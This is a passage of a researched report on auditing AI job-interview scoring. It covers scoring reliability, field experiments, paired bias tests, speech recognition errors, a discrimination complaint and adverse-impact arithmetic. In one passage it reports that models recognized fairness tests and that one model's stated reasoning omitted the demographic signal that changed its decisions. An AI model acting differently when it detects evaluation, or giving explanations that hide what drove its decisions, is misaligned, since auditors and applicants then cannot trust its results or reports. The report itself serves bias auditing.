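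The models used little of the five-point scale. Of their ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire", less than 1% were "Strong Hire" and none were "No Hire". Zhu and colleagues call this scale collapse, but their materials may explain much of it. All ten answers came from a popular collection of model answers, so none was likely to be terrible, and the scale had labels but no descriptions of what earns each rating. Similar answers also lower the reliability figures, because the same random variation matters more when the true differences are small.

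The study therefore shows that an LLM with a vague scale can be unreliable, but not how the same models would do with a good scale. It also had no human ratings, so it can't show which model was right.

### Whether AI interview reports help recruiters

Most of these studies compare scores with other scores, but *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's assessment leads recruiters to choose better candidates. It used a system from the recruitment platform micro1 that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes with adaptive follow-ups. An LLM then rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters receive a report with these ratings, an overall score, and links to the video and transcript, which they rarely open.

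In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to a recruiter who saw the report, the résumé and a résumé score, or to one who did not see the report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of the applicants chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so its true value could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

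The second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, compared a hiring process that required the AI interview with one that did not. Pass rates differed by 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8, so chance alone could explain the difference. About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it, so any improvement may come partly from less motivated applicants dropping out.

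These results are promising for junior technical jobs, where résumés reveal little. In the platform's historical data, the report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview more for junior candidates than for others. But passing an interview isn't the same as doing the job well. The experiments also tested whether a report helps recruiters, not whether they should decide on its scores alone. Two of the four researchers had ties to micro1.

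Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) found in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* that fully automating the screening of teaching applicants with GPT-4 raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points. This result is not evidence about interview scores, because the AI graded applications before the interview phase, as Awuah describes in the trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

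### Recruiters and an AI tool score the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, made the most direct comparison of human and AI scoring. In 2024 they advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. Applicants recorded answers to five questions, and the researchers analyzed 1,019 of these interviews. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. A widely used commercial tool, trained on more than 125,000 human-rated interviews, scored only the transcripts. The recruiters and the tool used the same scoring criteria.

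The two sets of scores correlated at 0.43, while the recruiters' scores correlated with one another at 0.66 on 100 interviews that all four rated. About a year later, the researchers found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn and checked who had a new job or role, who had moved from unemployment into work, and who held a senior title.

| Result | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.25 SD higher | 0.11 SD lower |
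| Underrepresented minorities' average score compared with others' | 0.19 SD higher | 0.14 SD lower |
| Men among the top quarter of scores | 48% | 63% |
| Underrepresented minorities among the top quarter | 37% | 30% |
| Change in chance of a new job or role, per SD of score | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Change in chance of leaving unemployment, per SD | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in chance of a senior title, per SD | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

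SD stands for standard deviation. The underrepresented minorities were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, and the comparison group was mostly white and Asian. The recruiters' gap between men and women could be due to chance.

The AI tool's shortlist was more diverse, but men's selection rate fell below the four-fifths threshold. Men made up 59% of the people scored and 48% of the tool's top quarter, so they would have advanced at about 0.65 times the rate of women. In the recruiters' ranking, women in the top quarter would have advanced at about 0.84 times the rate of men. We can't tell which ranking was more accurate. The recruiters may have reacted to applicants' voices or appearance, or noticed something relevant that the transcript left out.

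The AI scores predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters' scores, but both were weak predictors. The AI score accounted for 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' score for 0.6%. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the difference between them was statistically clear only for holding a senior title. That outcome was not in the study's registered plan, and some applicants may have held a senior title before they applied.

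A new job is also a weak sign of ability, because it may reflect how hard someone was looking, and an excellent worker may stay in their current job. In the micro1 study, 23% of applicants who had passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 21% of those who had failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. Avery and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the AI tool captured something the recruiters missed, but not that it selected better workers.

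First impressions may have caused part of the recruiters' trouble. Their scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI tool, and the later scores added almost nothing to their predictions. An employer can reduce this problem without AI by having raters switch applicants after each answer. HireVue's evaluators did this, which kept them from carrying an impression of an applicant from one question to the next.

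### How recorded interviews shrink the applicant pool

A score can help an employer choose only among people who finish the interview. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned all 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live video interview with a person, or no interview. Only 40% of those assigned to the recorded interview completed it, while 85% of those with no interview clicked a link to confirm that they were still interested. The live interview is a fairer comparison, since clicking a link takes far less effort than an interview. In the live group, 68% took part, although the researchers invited only 94 people.

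AI scoring was not the main reason people left. Applicants who were told that AI would evaluate their recording were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview than those who expected a human evaluator, a difference that could be due to chance. Video lowered completion by 6 percentage points compared with audio alone. In a separate experiment with 606 people in similar occupations, participants thought a recorded interview was less fair than a live one and that the employer had probably invited more competing applicants to it.

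Among applicants with the top 10% of résumé scores, 44% completed a recorded interview, while 92% continued when there was no interview, so the interviews weren't just filtering out weak applicants. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but equally likely to continue without one. An employer can therefore end up with fewer women even when its tool scores them higher, if the interview causes more of them to drop out.

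### Why consistent scores can still be wrong

Random variation weakens a score's ability to predict performance. If repeat reliability is r, the score's correlation with performance is √r times what it would be without that variation. A reliability of 0.85 leaves 92% of the correlation, and a reliability of 0.16 leaves 40%.

Rating the same answer several times and averaging the results helps. With k ratings, reliability rises to

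kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging ten ratings would raise a reliability of 0.16 to about 0.66, but it reduces only errors that differ from one rating to the next. If a model consistently rates long, polished answers too highly, their average scores will also be too high. Consistency alone doesn't make scores useful, since a scorer that gave every applicant a 3 would be perfectly consistent but useless for telling applicants apart.

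A model that closely matches human ratings will also reproduce the raters' mistakes, so an employer still has to check its scores against how people later perform on the job.

### Missing evidence is not evidence of inability

An applicant who says only "I just fixed it" may also have traced the cause and told the shift lead, so a low score for follow-up would count missing information as evidence of poor work. An answer such as "I knew it was short, but I shipped it anyway" does provide that evidence.

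Existing products differ in how they treat answers that give too little evidence. The tool in the study by Avery and colleagues gave no score to 25 applicants whose answers were too short. The micro1 system's lowest rating, "Not Familiar", covers anyone who did not demonstrate a skill. An expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of judgments about whether the candidate had demonstrated any proficiency. This is good evidence that the AI detected what candidates demonstrated, but a candidate may know a skill and not show it in one interview.

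Alsayed tested a procedure that keeps silence separate from poor performance. An LLM checks each answer against three criteria and labels the evidence for each as positive, negative or insufficient. It must support a positive or negative label with a quotation, and an ordinary program then checks that the quoted words appear in the answer. Three rules follow:

- **Advance** if all three criteria have verified positive evidence.
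- **Reject** if at least one criterion has verified negative evidence.
- **Defer** in every other case.

Suppose the warehouse criteria are noticing the error, correcting it and following up on the cause. The short answer gives positive evidence for the first two and no evidence on the third, so the procedure defers. It rejects the applicant who knowingly shipped the short box.

The quotation check catches invented evidence. If the LLM invented the quotation "I told my shift lead", the program wouldn't find those words in the applicant's answer. The check can't catch a bad interpretation, such as treating "I just fixed it" as proof that the applicant traced the cause. In the final test, 6 of 648 judgments failed the check.

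A further rule tested whether wording affected the decision. Each answer came in standard, conversational and concise versions. If an LLM had judged the versions equivalent in meaning, the procedure kept its decisions only when it advanced all three or rejected all three. Otherwise it deferred all three.

Alsayed generated 540 synthetic answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. The final test used 216 of them and compared each decision with a reference decision, which an LLM had also helped produce.

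| Approach | Advanced or rejected | Disagreed with reference | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average numerical score, deferring the middle range | 154 | 3 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 16 |
| Evidence labels and quotation check | 195 | 8 (4.1%) | 21 |
| Labels, quotation check and wording rule | 184 | 7 (3.8%) | 32 |

Deferring more answers generally meant fewer disagreements, but the extra safeguards were not very selective. Compared with evidence labels alone, the full procedure had two fewer disagreements and 14 fewer decisions that matched the reference. The wording rule deferred 11 more answers, which accounted for 10 of the 14 lost matches. It did better in an earlier round, when 11 of its 26 extra deferrals removed a disagreement. Simple averaging had the lowest disagreement rate, but it deferred 29% of answers.

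The study's most worrying result is that the evidence-label approach made a decision on 58 of the 72 final-test answers written to leave out necessary information. It disagreed with the reference on seven of those 58, including all six cases in which it advanced someone the reference did not. The reference deferred only 22 of the 216 answers. The synthetic answers may have contained more information than intended, or LLMs may tend to fill gaps with assumptions. The study can't separate these explanations, because models from one family wrote the answers and helped to judge them, and no independent experts checked the results.

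Those limits also mean that the disagreement rates are not error rates. There were no real applicants, no measures of job performance and no comparisons between demographic groups. The wording rule would be harder to use in practice because a real applicant gives only one version of an answer, and the employer would have to generate the others.

The distinction between missing and negative evidence is still worth adopting, and an AI interviewer can ask for missing evidence before the interview ends. If the applicant doesn't say what happened after fixing the order, the system can ask the approved probe, "What happened after that?" A recorded interview doesn't allow follow-up questions, so a person has to review the answer or contact the applicant.

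Following up deferrals takes staff time. If real applicants were deferred as often as the synthetic answers were under the full procedure, a campaign with 10,000 applicants would produce about 1,500 deferrals, or 250 hours of work at ten minutes each. If nobody follows up before the jobs are filled, those applicants have in effect been rejected because of information missing from their answers.

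## Testing whether similar applicants are treated alike

Follow-up questions give applicants a fair chance only if the interviewer asks them of everyone who needs them. Suppose two people apply for the warehouse job and both say of the mistaken order, "I just fixed it." The system asks one of them, "What happened after that?" and moves on with the other. The difference may be due to chance, or to the second applicant's name or accent, and one pair of interviews can't show which. To find out, an auditor can run a paired test, which repeats the comparison many times and changes only the name or accent.

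### Where unequal treatment comes from

An applicant may reveal a protected characteristic in an answer, for example by describing a mistake they caught while volunteering at a mosque. An LLM may also infer one from a name, and some systems can use the voice or face. Removing names helps, but other clues remain. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni network to anonymized résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. LLMs favored applicants linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

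The way applicants speak can also reveal their group, and *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) offers a benchmark for testing whether this affects how LLMs evaluate them. A speech model that works directly from audio receives the applicant's accent, unlike the LLM in a cascade, which reads only a transcript.

Even if the LLM knows nothing about who is speaking, it may judge applicants with some accents, dialects or speech disabilities on worse transcripts.

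The interviewer might also give one applicant more probes, a hint or longer to think, and interrupt another. Ghate and colleagues wrote rules for their simulated interviewer under which giving someone materially different questions because of their background is a clear breach, but changing the difficulty because of a demographic guess is only a partial one. An employer should be stricter, because asking someone harder questions based on a guess about their race is still treating them differently because of race.

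| What happens | How the law would usually classify it |
|---|---|
| The LLM lowers a score because the name suggests a woman | Disparate treatment |
| The LLM offers fewer probes to applicants it takes to be over 40 | Disparate treatment |
| The recognizer makes more errors with one group's accent | Unequal error, which may lead to adverse impact |
| The system moves on after one second of silence for everyone | An equal rule that may screen out applicants who stammer and call for an accommodation |

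An applicant may get fewer probes because the LLM reacted to a name, or because a garbled transcript led it to label the answer "off topic". An auditor can tell these causes apart by running the test once with typed answers and once with recordings. In a cascade, a gap that appears only with recordings probably comes from the speech recognizer.

### Running a paired test

The method comes from experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 study in which fictitious résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A test with interviews takes more preparation than one with résumés, because the applicant's answers depend on what the interviewer asks.

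1. Write a set of answers, and a fixed reply to every approved probe. Include many answers near the pass mark, because a very strong or very weak answer will get the same decision whatever the name. If the interviewer improvises a question, the simulated applicant gives a stock reply such as "I don't have anything to add."
2. Make versions that differ only in one signal of group membership. Use many names or several speakers for each group, so that one unusual name or voice doesn't decide the result.
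3. Run every version through the complete system, with the employer's real instructions, in random order and more than once.
4. Compare the two versions of each answer on the score, the decision to advance, and the interviewer's conduct: its probes, hints, interruptions and how long it waited.
5. Check the test itself. Run identical versions against each other to see how much the results vary by chance, and plant a known difference to see whether the method finds it.

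Testers can easily change more than one thing by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) saw an apparent penalty of 0.32 against Black names when they reworded their instructions. The two groups had received different applications, so the penalty shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same ones.

A test may also find no difference because the LLM missed the cue to the applicant's group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the group that each résumé was meant to suggest. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

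To compare the wording of an interviewer's replies, the auditor needs a judge who doesn't know which applicant received which reply. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes such a design for speech models. The models receive the same questions in six accents, and an LLM then compares their replies for helpfulness, competence, formality and condescension without being told the speaker's accent or gender.

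Yashwant, Dubey and Kumar (2026) list suitable statistics in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. For scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. McNemar's test makes a similar check for yes-or-no results. Auditors also have to correct for making many comparisons, because 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two apparent findings by chance alone.

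### A worked example with probes

Suppose the auditor writes 200 incomplete answers, each of which should get a probe under the warehouse protocol. The system interviews each simulated applicant twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B.

| | B version got a probe | B version got none |
|---|---|---|
| **A version got a probe** | 140 | 30 |
| **A version got none** | 12 | 18 |

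The A versions got 170 probes (85%) and the B versions 152 (76%). In 158 pairs the system treated both versions the same, so those pairs don't show which group it favors. In the other 42, only the A version got a probe 30 times and only the B version 12 times. If the system were merely erratic, the split would be about 21 each way.

McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is. With *b* pairs favoring one group and *c* favoring the other,

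χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (18 − 1)² / 42 ≈ 6.9

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 6.9 would do so less than 1% of the time. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the names affect the probes. With only 20 pairs, the split might have been 3 to 1, giving a value of 0.25, which is too low to be good evidence of an effect.

Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect. At this level of random disagreement, 200 pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of nine percentage points, but a two-point gap would take about 4,100 pairs for the same chance.

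Those pairs should come from different answers. If the auditor writes 20 answers and runs each ten times, the ten runs of each answer will resemble one another, so it is safer to average them and compare the 20 averages. Gao and colleagues, who tested four pairs of applicants for each job posting, similarly treated the posting rather than the pair as the independent observation.

Average scores alone could hide the harm. If a probe usually raises an incomplete answer from 3 to 4, the gap in this example lowers group B's average by only 0.09 points, but an applicant who misses a probe usually loses a full point. The auditor should also test complete answers, in case one group gets more unnecessary probes and so more chances to improve its answers.

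### What paired tests have found in LLMs

Most published tests concern résumés, not interviews. One of the best known, a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), found that AI models preferred résumés with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Newer language models mostly don't show this pattern.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 LLMs whether to advance an applicant to a phone screen. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of profiles identical except for a distinctively White or Black name. They also compared men's and women's names in 13 of the models. The table shows the gap in the share of applicants advanced, in percentage points, for five of the models.

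| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favored White or male names. When only one version in a pair advanced, it was the White version 953 times and the Black version 443 times. Every later model either showed no reliable racial gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favored women, by up to 5.80 points. These gaps are similar in size to those among human employers. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 points. Among 5,000 applicants, a gap that size would mean about 105 fewer people get a call.

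Other tests found almost no difference in treatment. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a gap much above half a point. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no bias by name in four LLMs, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

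Keita and colleagues asked a different question and found a consistent advantage for men. They had five mostly older models estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in their descriptions of the applicants as well as in the names, with men called "decisive" and women "empathetic", for example. In another experiment, with 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every case. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of the cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

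So the direction of bias depends on which model an employer uses and what it asks the model to do. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness tests of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

A small average gap can also hide differences in how a model weighs evidence. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancer profiles and projects three times each. Names had little effect on average, but the model weighted skills and experience differently depending on the person's apparent gender and ethnicity. Only 2.48% of the combinations got different scores across the three runs.

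### How realistic context changes the result

A model can pass a simple test for bias and still show bias in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks included an instruction against discrimination in every test. With plain prompts, four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in the share of applicants they would interview. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. When the employer was Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

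The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever bias appeared, it favored Black and female applicants. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

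An employer can't rely on an LLM's explanation to show that a score is fair. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

These results don't contradict the near-zero gaps in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, which used newer models but short, plain prompts. We can't tell from either study how the newer models behave with a real employer's instructions.

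Models may also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model one application under four names and asked it what the request was for, it described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models ranked all such applicants as equal, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. When the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality, models mentioned a test unprompted only 2% of the time. An auditor should therefore mix test interviews in with ordinary ones and never present the two versions together. Another reason to avoid side-by-side comparison is that the order of the résumés significantly changed which one an LLM picked in a study by Roy and colleagues.

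Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by editing the model's internal calculations. The researchers found the direction **u** in which the vectors that represent text inside the LLM differ most consistently between, say, Black and White applicants, and moved every vector **v** to the midpoint *b* along it:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**

This usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model would have to ask the vendor to apply it.

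### The few tests on interview answers

*Invisible Filters* (Roy et al., 2025) is one of the few studies to use interview transcripts. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated anonymized answers from Indian participants lower than answers from British participants on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores were 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. This was not a paired test. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap may reflect the quality of the answers or a preference for a British style. The researchers also changed names that signaled gender, caste or region in the Indian transcripts while keeping the answers the same, and found no significant change in scores. Names may therefore affect interview scores less than the way people talk, and a name-swap test can't detect bias against a way of talking.

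Gaps in outcomes between racial groups can persist even when the model never sees a name. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed personal details from the résumés in about 10,000 real applications. Across nine general-purpose LLMs, the racial group least likely to score above the cutoff did so at 0.64 to 0.81 times the rate of the group most likely to. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing model that did better. Their comparison shows why an employer that passes a paired test still has to compare outcomes, although it can't separate bias from differences in qualifications.

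None of these studies measured whether an AI interviewer gives some groups more probes than others. An employer that wants to know will have to test its own system.

### Speech recognition errors by group

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* found average word error rates ranging from 15% for white speakers to 23% for ChicanX speakers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which several speech recognizers performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got half the words wrong on average.

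If each word in "I didn't miss a shift" had the same independent chance of an error, the whole sentence would be transcribed correctly 44% of the time for white speakers, 27% for ChicanX speakers and 3% for deaf speakers. These figures are rough because real errors cluster. Word error rate also gives a missing "a" the same weight as changing "didn't" to "did", which reverses the meaning.

An employer can use another paired test to measure how much speech recognition errors lower scores. It records several speakers from each group reading the same answers, then scores each recording twice, once from a correct transcript and once from the speech recognizer's. If the recognizer's transcripts lower scores by an average of 0.1 points for white speakers and 0.3 for Black speakers, the extra 0.2 points come from the recognizer, since both groups read the same words. The recordings should include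 phone calls with background noise if applicants will call from noisy places.

### Accommodating deaf applicants and applicants who stammer

An accommodation can change how an applicant receives questions and gives answers without changing the questions, probes or rating scale. A deaf applicant may need accurate captions for every instruction and question, including improvised follow-ups. Automatic captions have the same weaknesses as the speech recognizer, so live captions typed by a trained person, a service known as CART, are more reliable. Some applicants will want a sign language interpreter instead. A deaf applicant who speaks also needs a way to answer without the recognizer, such as typing or talking to a person.

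For an applicant who stammers, the system should wait much longer before treating silence as the end of an answer, and it should lift any time limit. It should also remove repeated sounds and words from the transcript before scoring, or let the applicant type. The scorer shouldn't rate fluency unless the job requires it. The error rates above don't cover people who stammer, so an employer can't assume its speech recognizer works for them.

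Applicants' needs vary, so the system should ask them what would help rather than infer it from a diagnosis. HireVue states that it measures its platform against WCAG 2.1 AA, a common standard for accessible websites. That is useful, but an accessible page doesn't help an applicant whose speech the software can't transcribe.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The ACLU's complaint concerns a Deaf Pawnee woman, identified as D.K., who had worked seasonally for the software company Intuit since 2019 and earned a bonus every year. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue video interview.

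According to the complaint, the invitation gave a contact for technical support but none for accommodations. D.K. asked for CART captioning anyway. She didn't ask for an interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters couldn't convey complex tax concepts. She also feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software. She found no such option and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words.

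Intuit rejected her in August 2024. The next month, she received feedback to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". The complaint alleges disability and race discrimination under federal and Colorado law.

It also describes an earlier failure in automated measurement of protocol adherence. Intuit had used software to check how closely D.K. followed scripts on customer calls. The software misrecognized her speech and reported departures from the script that she had not made. Intuit moved her to written chat and did not correct the measure.

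Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that it "is entirely without merit" and that Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment. An Intuit spokesperson said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Whether AI scored the interview is therefore in dispute, and D.K.'s inference that it did rests on weak evidence, the return address and generic wording of the feedback email. But the claim about captions doesn't depend on this, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a person or AI scores the answers.

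The ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. Neither agency appears to have published a decision by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

In October 2026, ACLU lawyers raised similar concerns about another vendor, Criteria Corporation. They asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company, mainly over a test of "emotional intelligence" that resembles clinical tests for autism (ACLU, 2026). The complaint also covers the company's AI video interviews, which the ACLU says may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

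### Does the interviewer's face matter?

Some AI interviewers appear on screen as a lifelike person, or avatar. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) tested whether the avatar's apparent race and sex affect how fair an interview seems. They recruited 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States, all of whom identified as Black or white, and randomly assigned each to an avatar that looked like a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The avatars had the same voice settings, clothing style and background. Each participant answered four questions for an imaginary customer support job and could be asked brief follow-ups. The avatar then rejected everyone with the same message.

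Participants perceived more bias when the avatar was of a different race from them. Those who shared only race or only sex with the avatar judged the process less fair than those who shared both or neither. Trust after the interview was high in every group.

The second result needs replication before an employer relies on it. It is surprising, since a partial match would seem better than none, and each group had only 51 to 57 people. An earlier experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which used recorded avatars, found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender. The second result also concerns only perceptions, because the researchers had decided on the rejection in advance.

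Matching each avatar's race to the applicant's could expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment, because the employer would have to ask about or guess each applicant's race and then assign avatars based on it. An employer can avoid this problem by using a voice without a face.

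## Calculating adverse impact

An employer whose AI interviewer passes a paired test still has to compare how many people from each group advance. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to determine whom to count, at which stage, and how large a gap could arise by chance.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number the employer assessed. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal enforcers generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is moving to rescind these guidelines.

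The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies published in 1979 to explain the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85 for Black, 0.80 for Hispanic and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants falls below the threshold. The ratio always compares a group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so men can fall short too, as they did in the study by Avery and colleagues.

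The agencies attached several qualifications to the rule:

- A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer's own conduct discouraged some groups from applying.
- A ratio below 0.80 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting campaign brought in unusual applicants from one group.
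- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.
- If an employer kept no records and has unusually few workers from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

The first qualification matters most when nearly everyone passes. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet the employer rejects Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact.

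An employer can still be liable with a ratio of 0.85. A ratio of 0.75 does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the interview may still be job-related. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability. An employer can calculate the same ratio for applicants over 40, but the 0.80 threshold does not officially apply to age. The ratio is seldom useful for disability, because employers rarely know who is disabled and a single rate would combine applicants with very different disabilities, such as deafness and back pain.

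The choice of 80% has no statistical basis. Most accounts trace the figure to a committee that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in the early 1970s. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describes the federal version as a practical device for keeping enforcement on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination.

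### A worked case

Suppose 200 women and 250 men complete the warehouse employer's AI interview, and 60 women and 100 men advance. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 80 would have advanced, so the shortfall is 20 women.

Chance could produce some gap even if the interview worked equally well for both sexes. The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts by assuming that everyone had the same chance of advancing and estimates that chance from all the applicants together:

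p̂ = (60 + 100) / (200 + 250) ≈ 0.356

It then divides the observed gap by the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.356 × 0.644 × (1/250 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.2

If there were no real difference, a z of 2.2 or more in either direction would turn up about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the gap is statistically significant. Courts often look for a gap of two or three standard deviations, which is a z of 2 or 3. That standard goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about jury selection.

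The ratio and the z-test can lead to different conclusions because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, while z depends heavily on it. The table compares this case with one a tenth of the size and with a large campaign where the gap is small.

| Women advancing | Men advancing | Impact ratio | z | Chance of a gap this large | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
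| 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0.75 | 2.2 | 3% | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0.75 | 0.7 | 49% | 0.33 to 1.71 |
| 2,850 of 5,000 (57%) | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.2% | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The last column gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. With *x* standing for the number who advance from each group, the interval is

exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 √((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂) )

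In the small case, the data fit anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a severe disadvantage for men. In the large campaign, there is almost certainly a real gap, but the ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold. Whether that gap matters in practice is a judgment, because 150 fewer women advanced, which is a lot of people, but a court might find a three-point difference too small to act on. In the original case, the interval includes 0.80, so the employer can be fairly sure that women do worse but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

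The four-fifths rule often raises false alarms when groups are small. If an interview gave 20 women and 25 men the same chance of advancing, one sex would still fall below the threshold more than half the time. With 200 women and 250 men, this would happen about 8% of the time. The z-test rarely raises such false alarms, but it misses real gaps in small groups. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, it would detect the difference about 60% of the time with the larger groups and only 10% of the time with the smaller ones. This is why the agencies chose a rule of thumb over a significance test as their main measure. An employer should calculate both, along with the interval and the shortfall.

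The z-test also assumes that each result is independent of the others. If an applicant applies three times and the vendor reuses one recorded interview, the three results are not independent, so the employer should count that person once for each job.

### Small samples and Fisher's exact test

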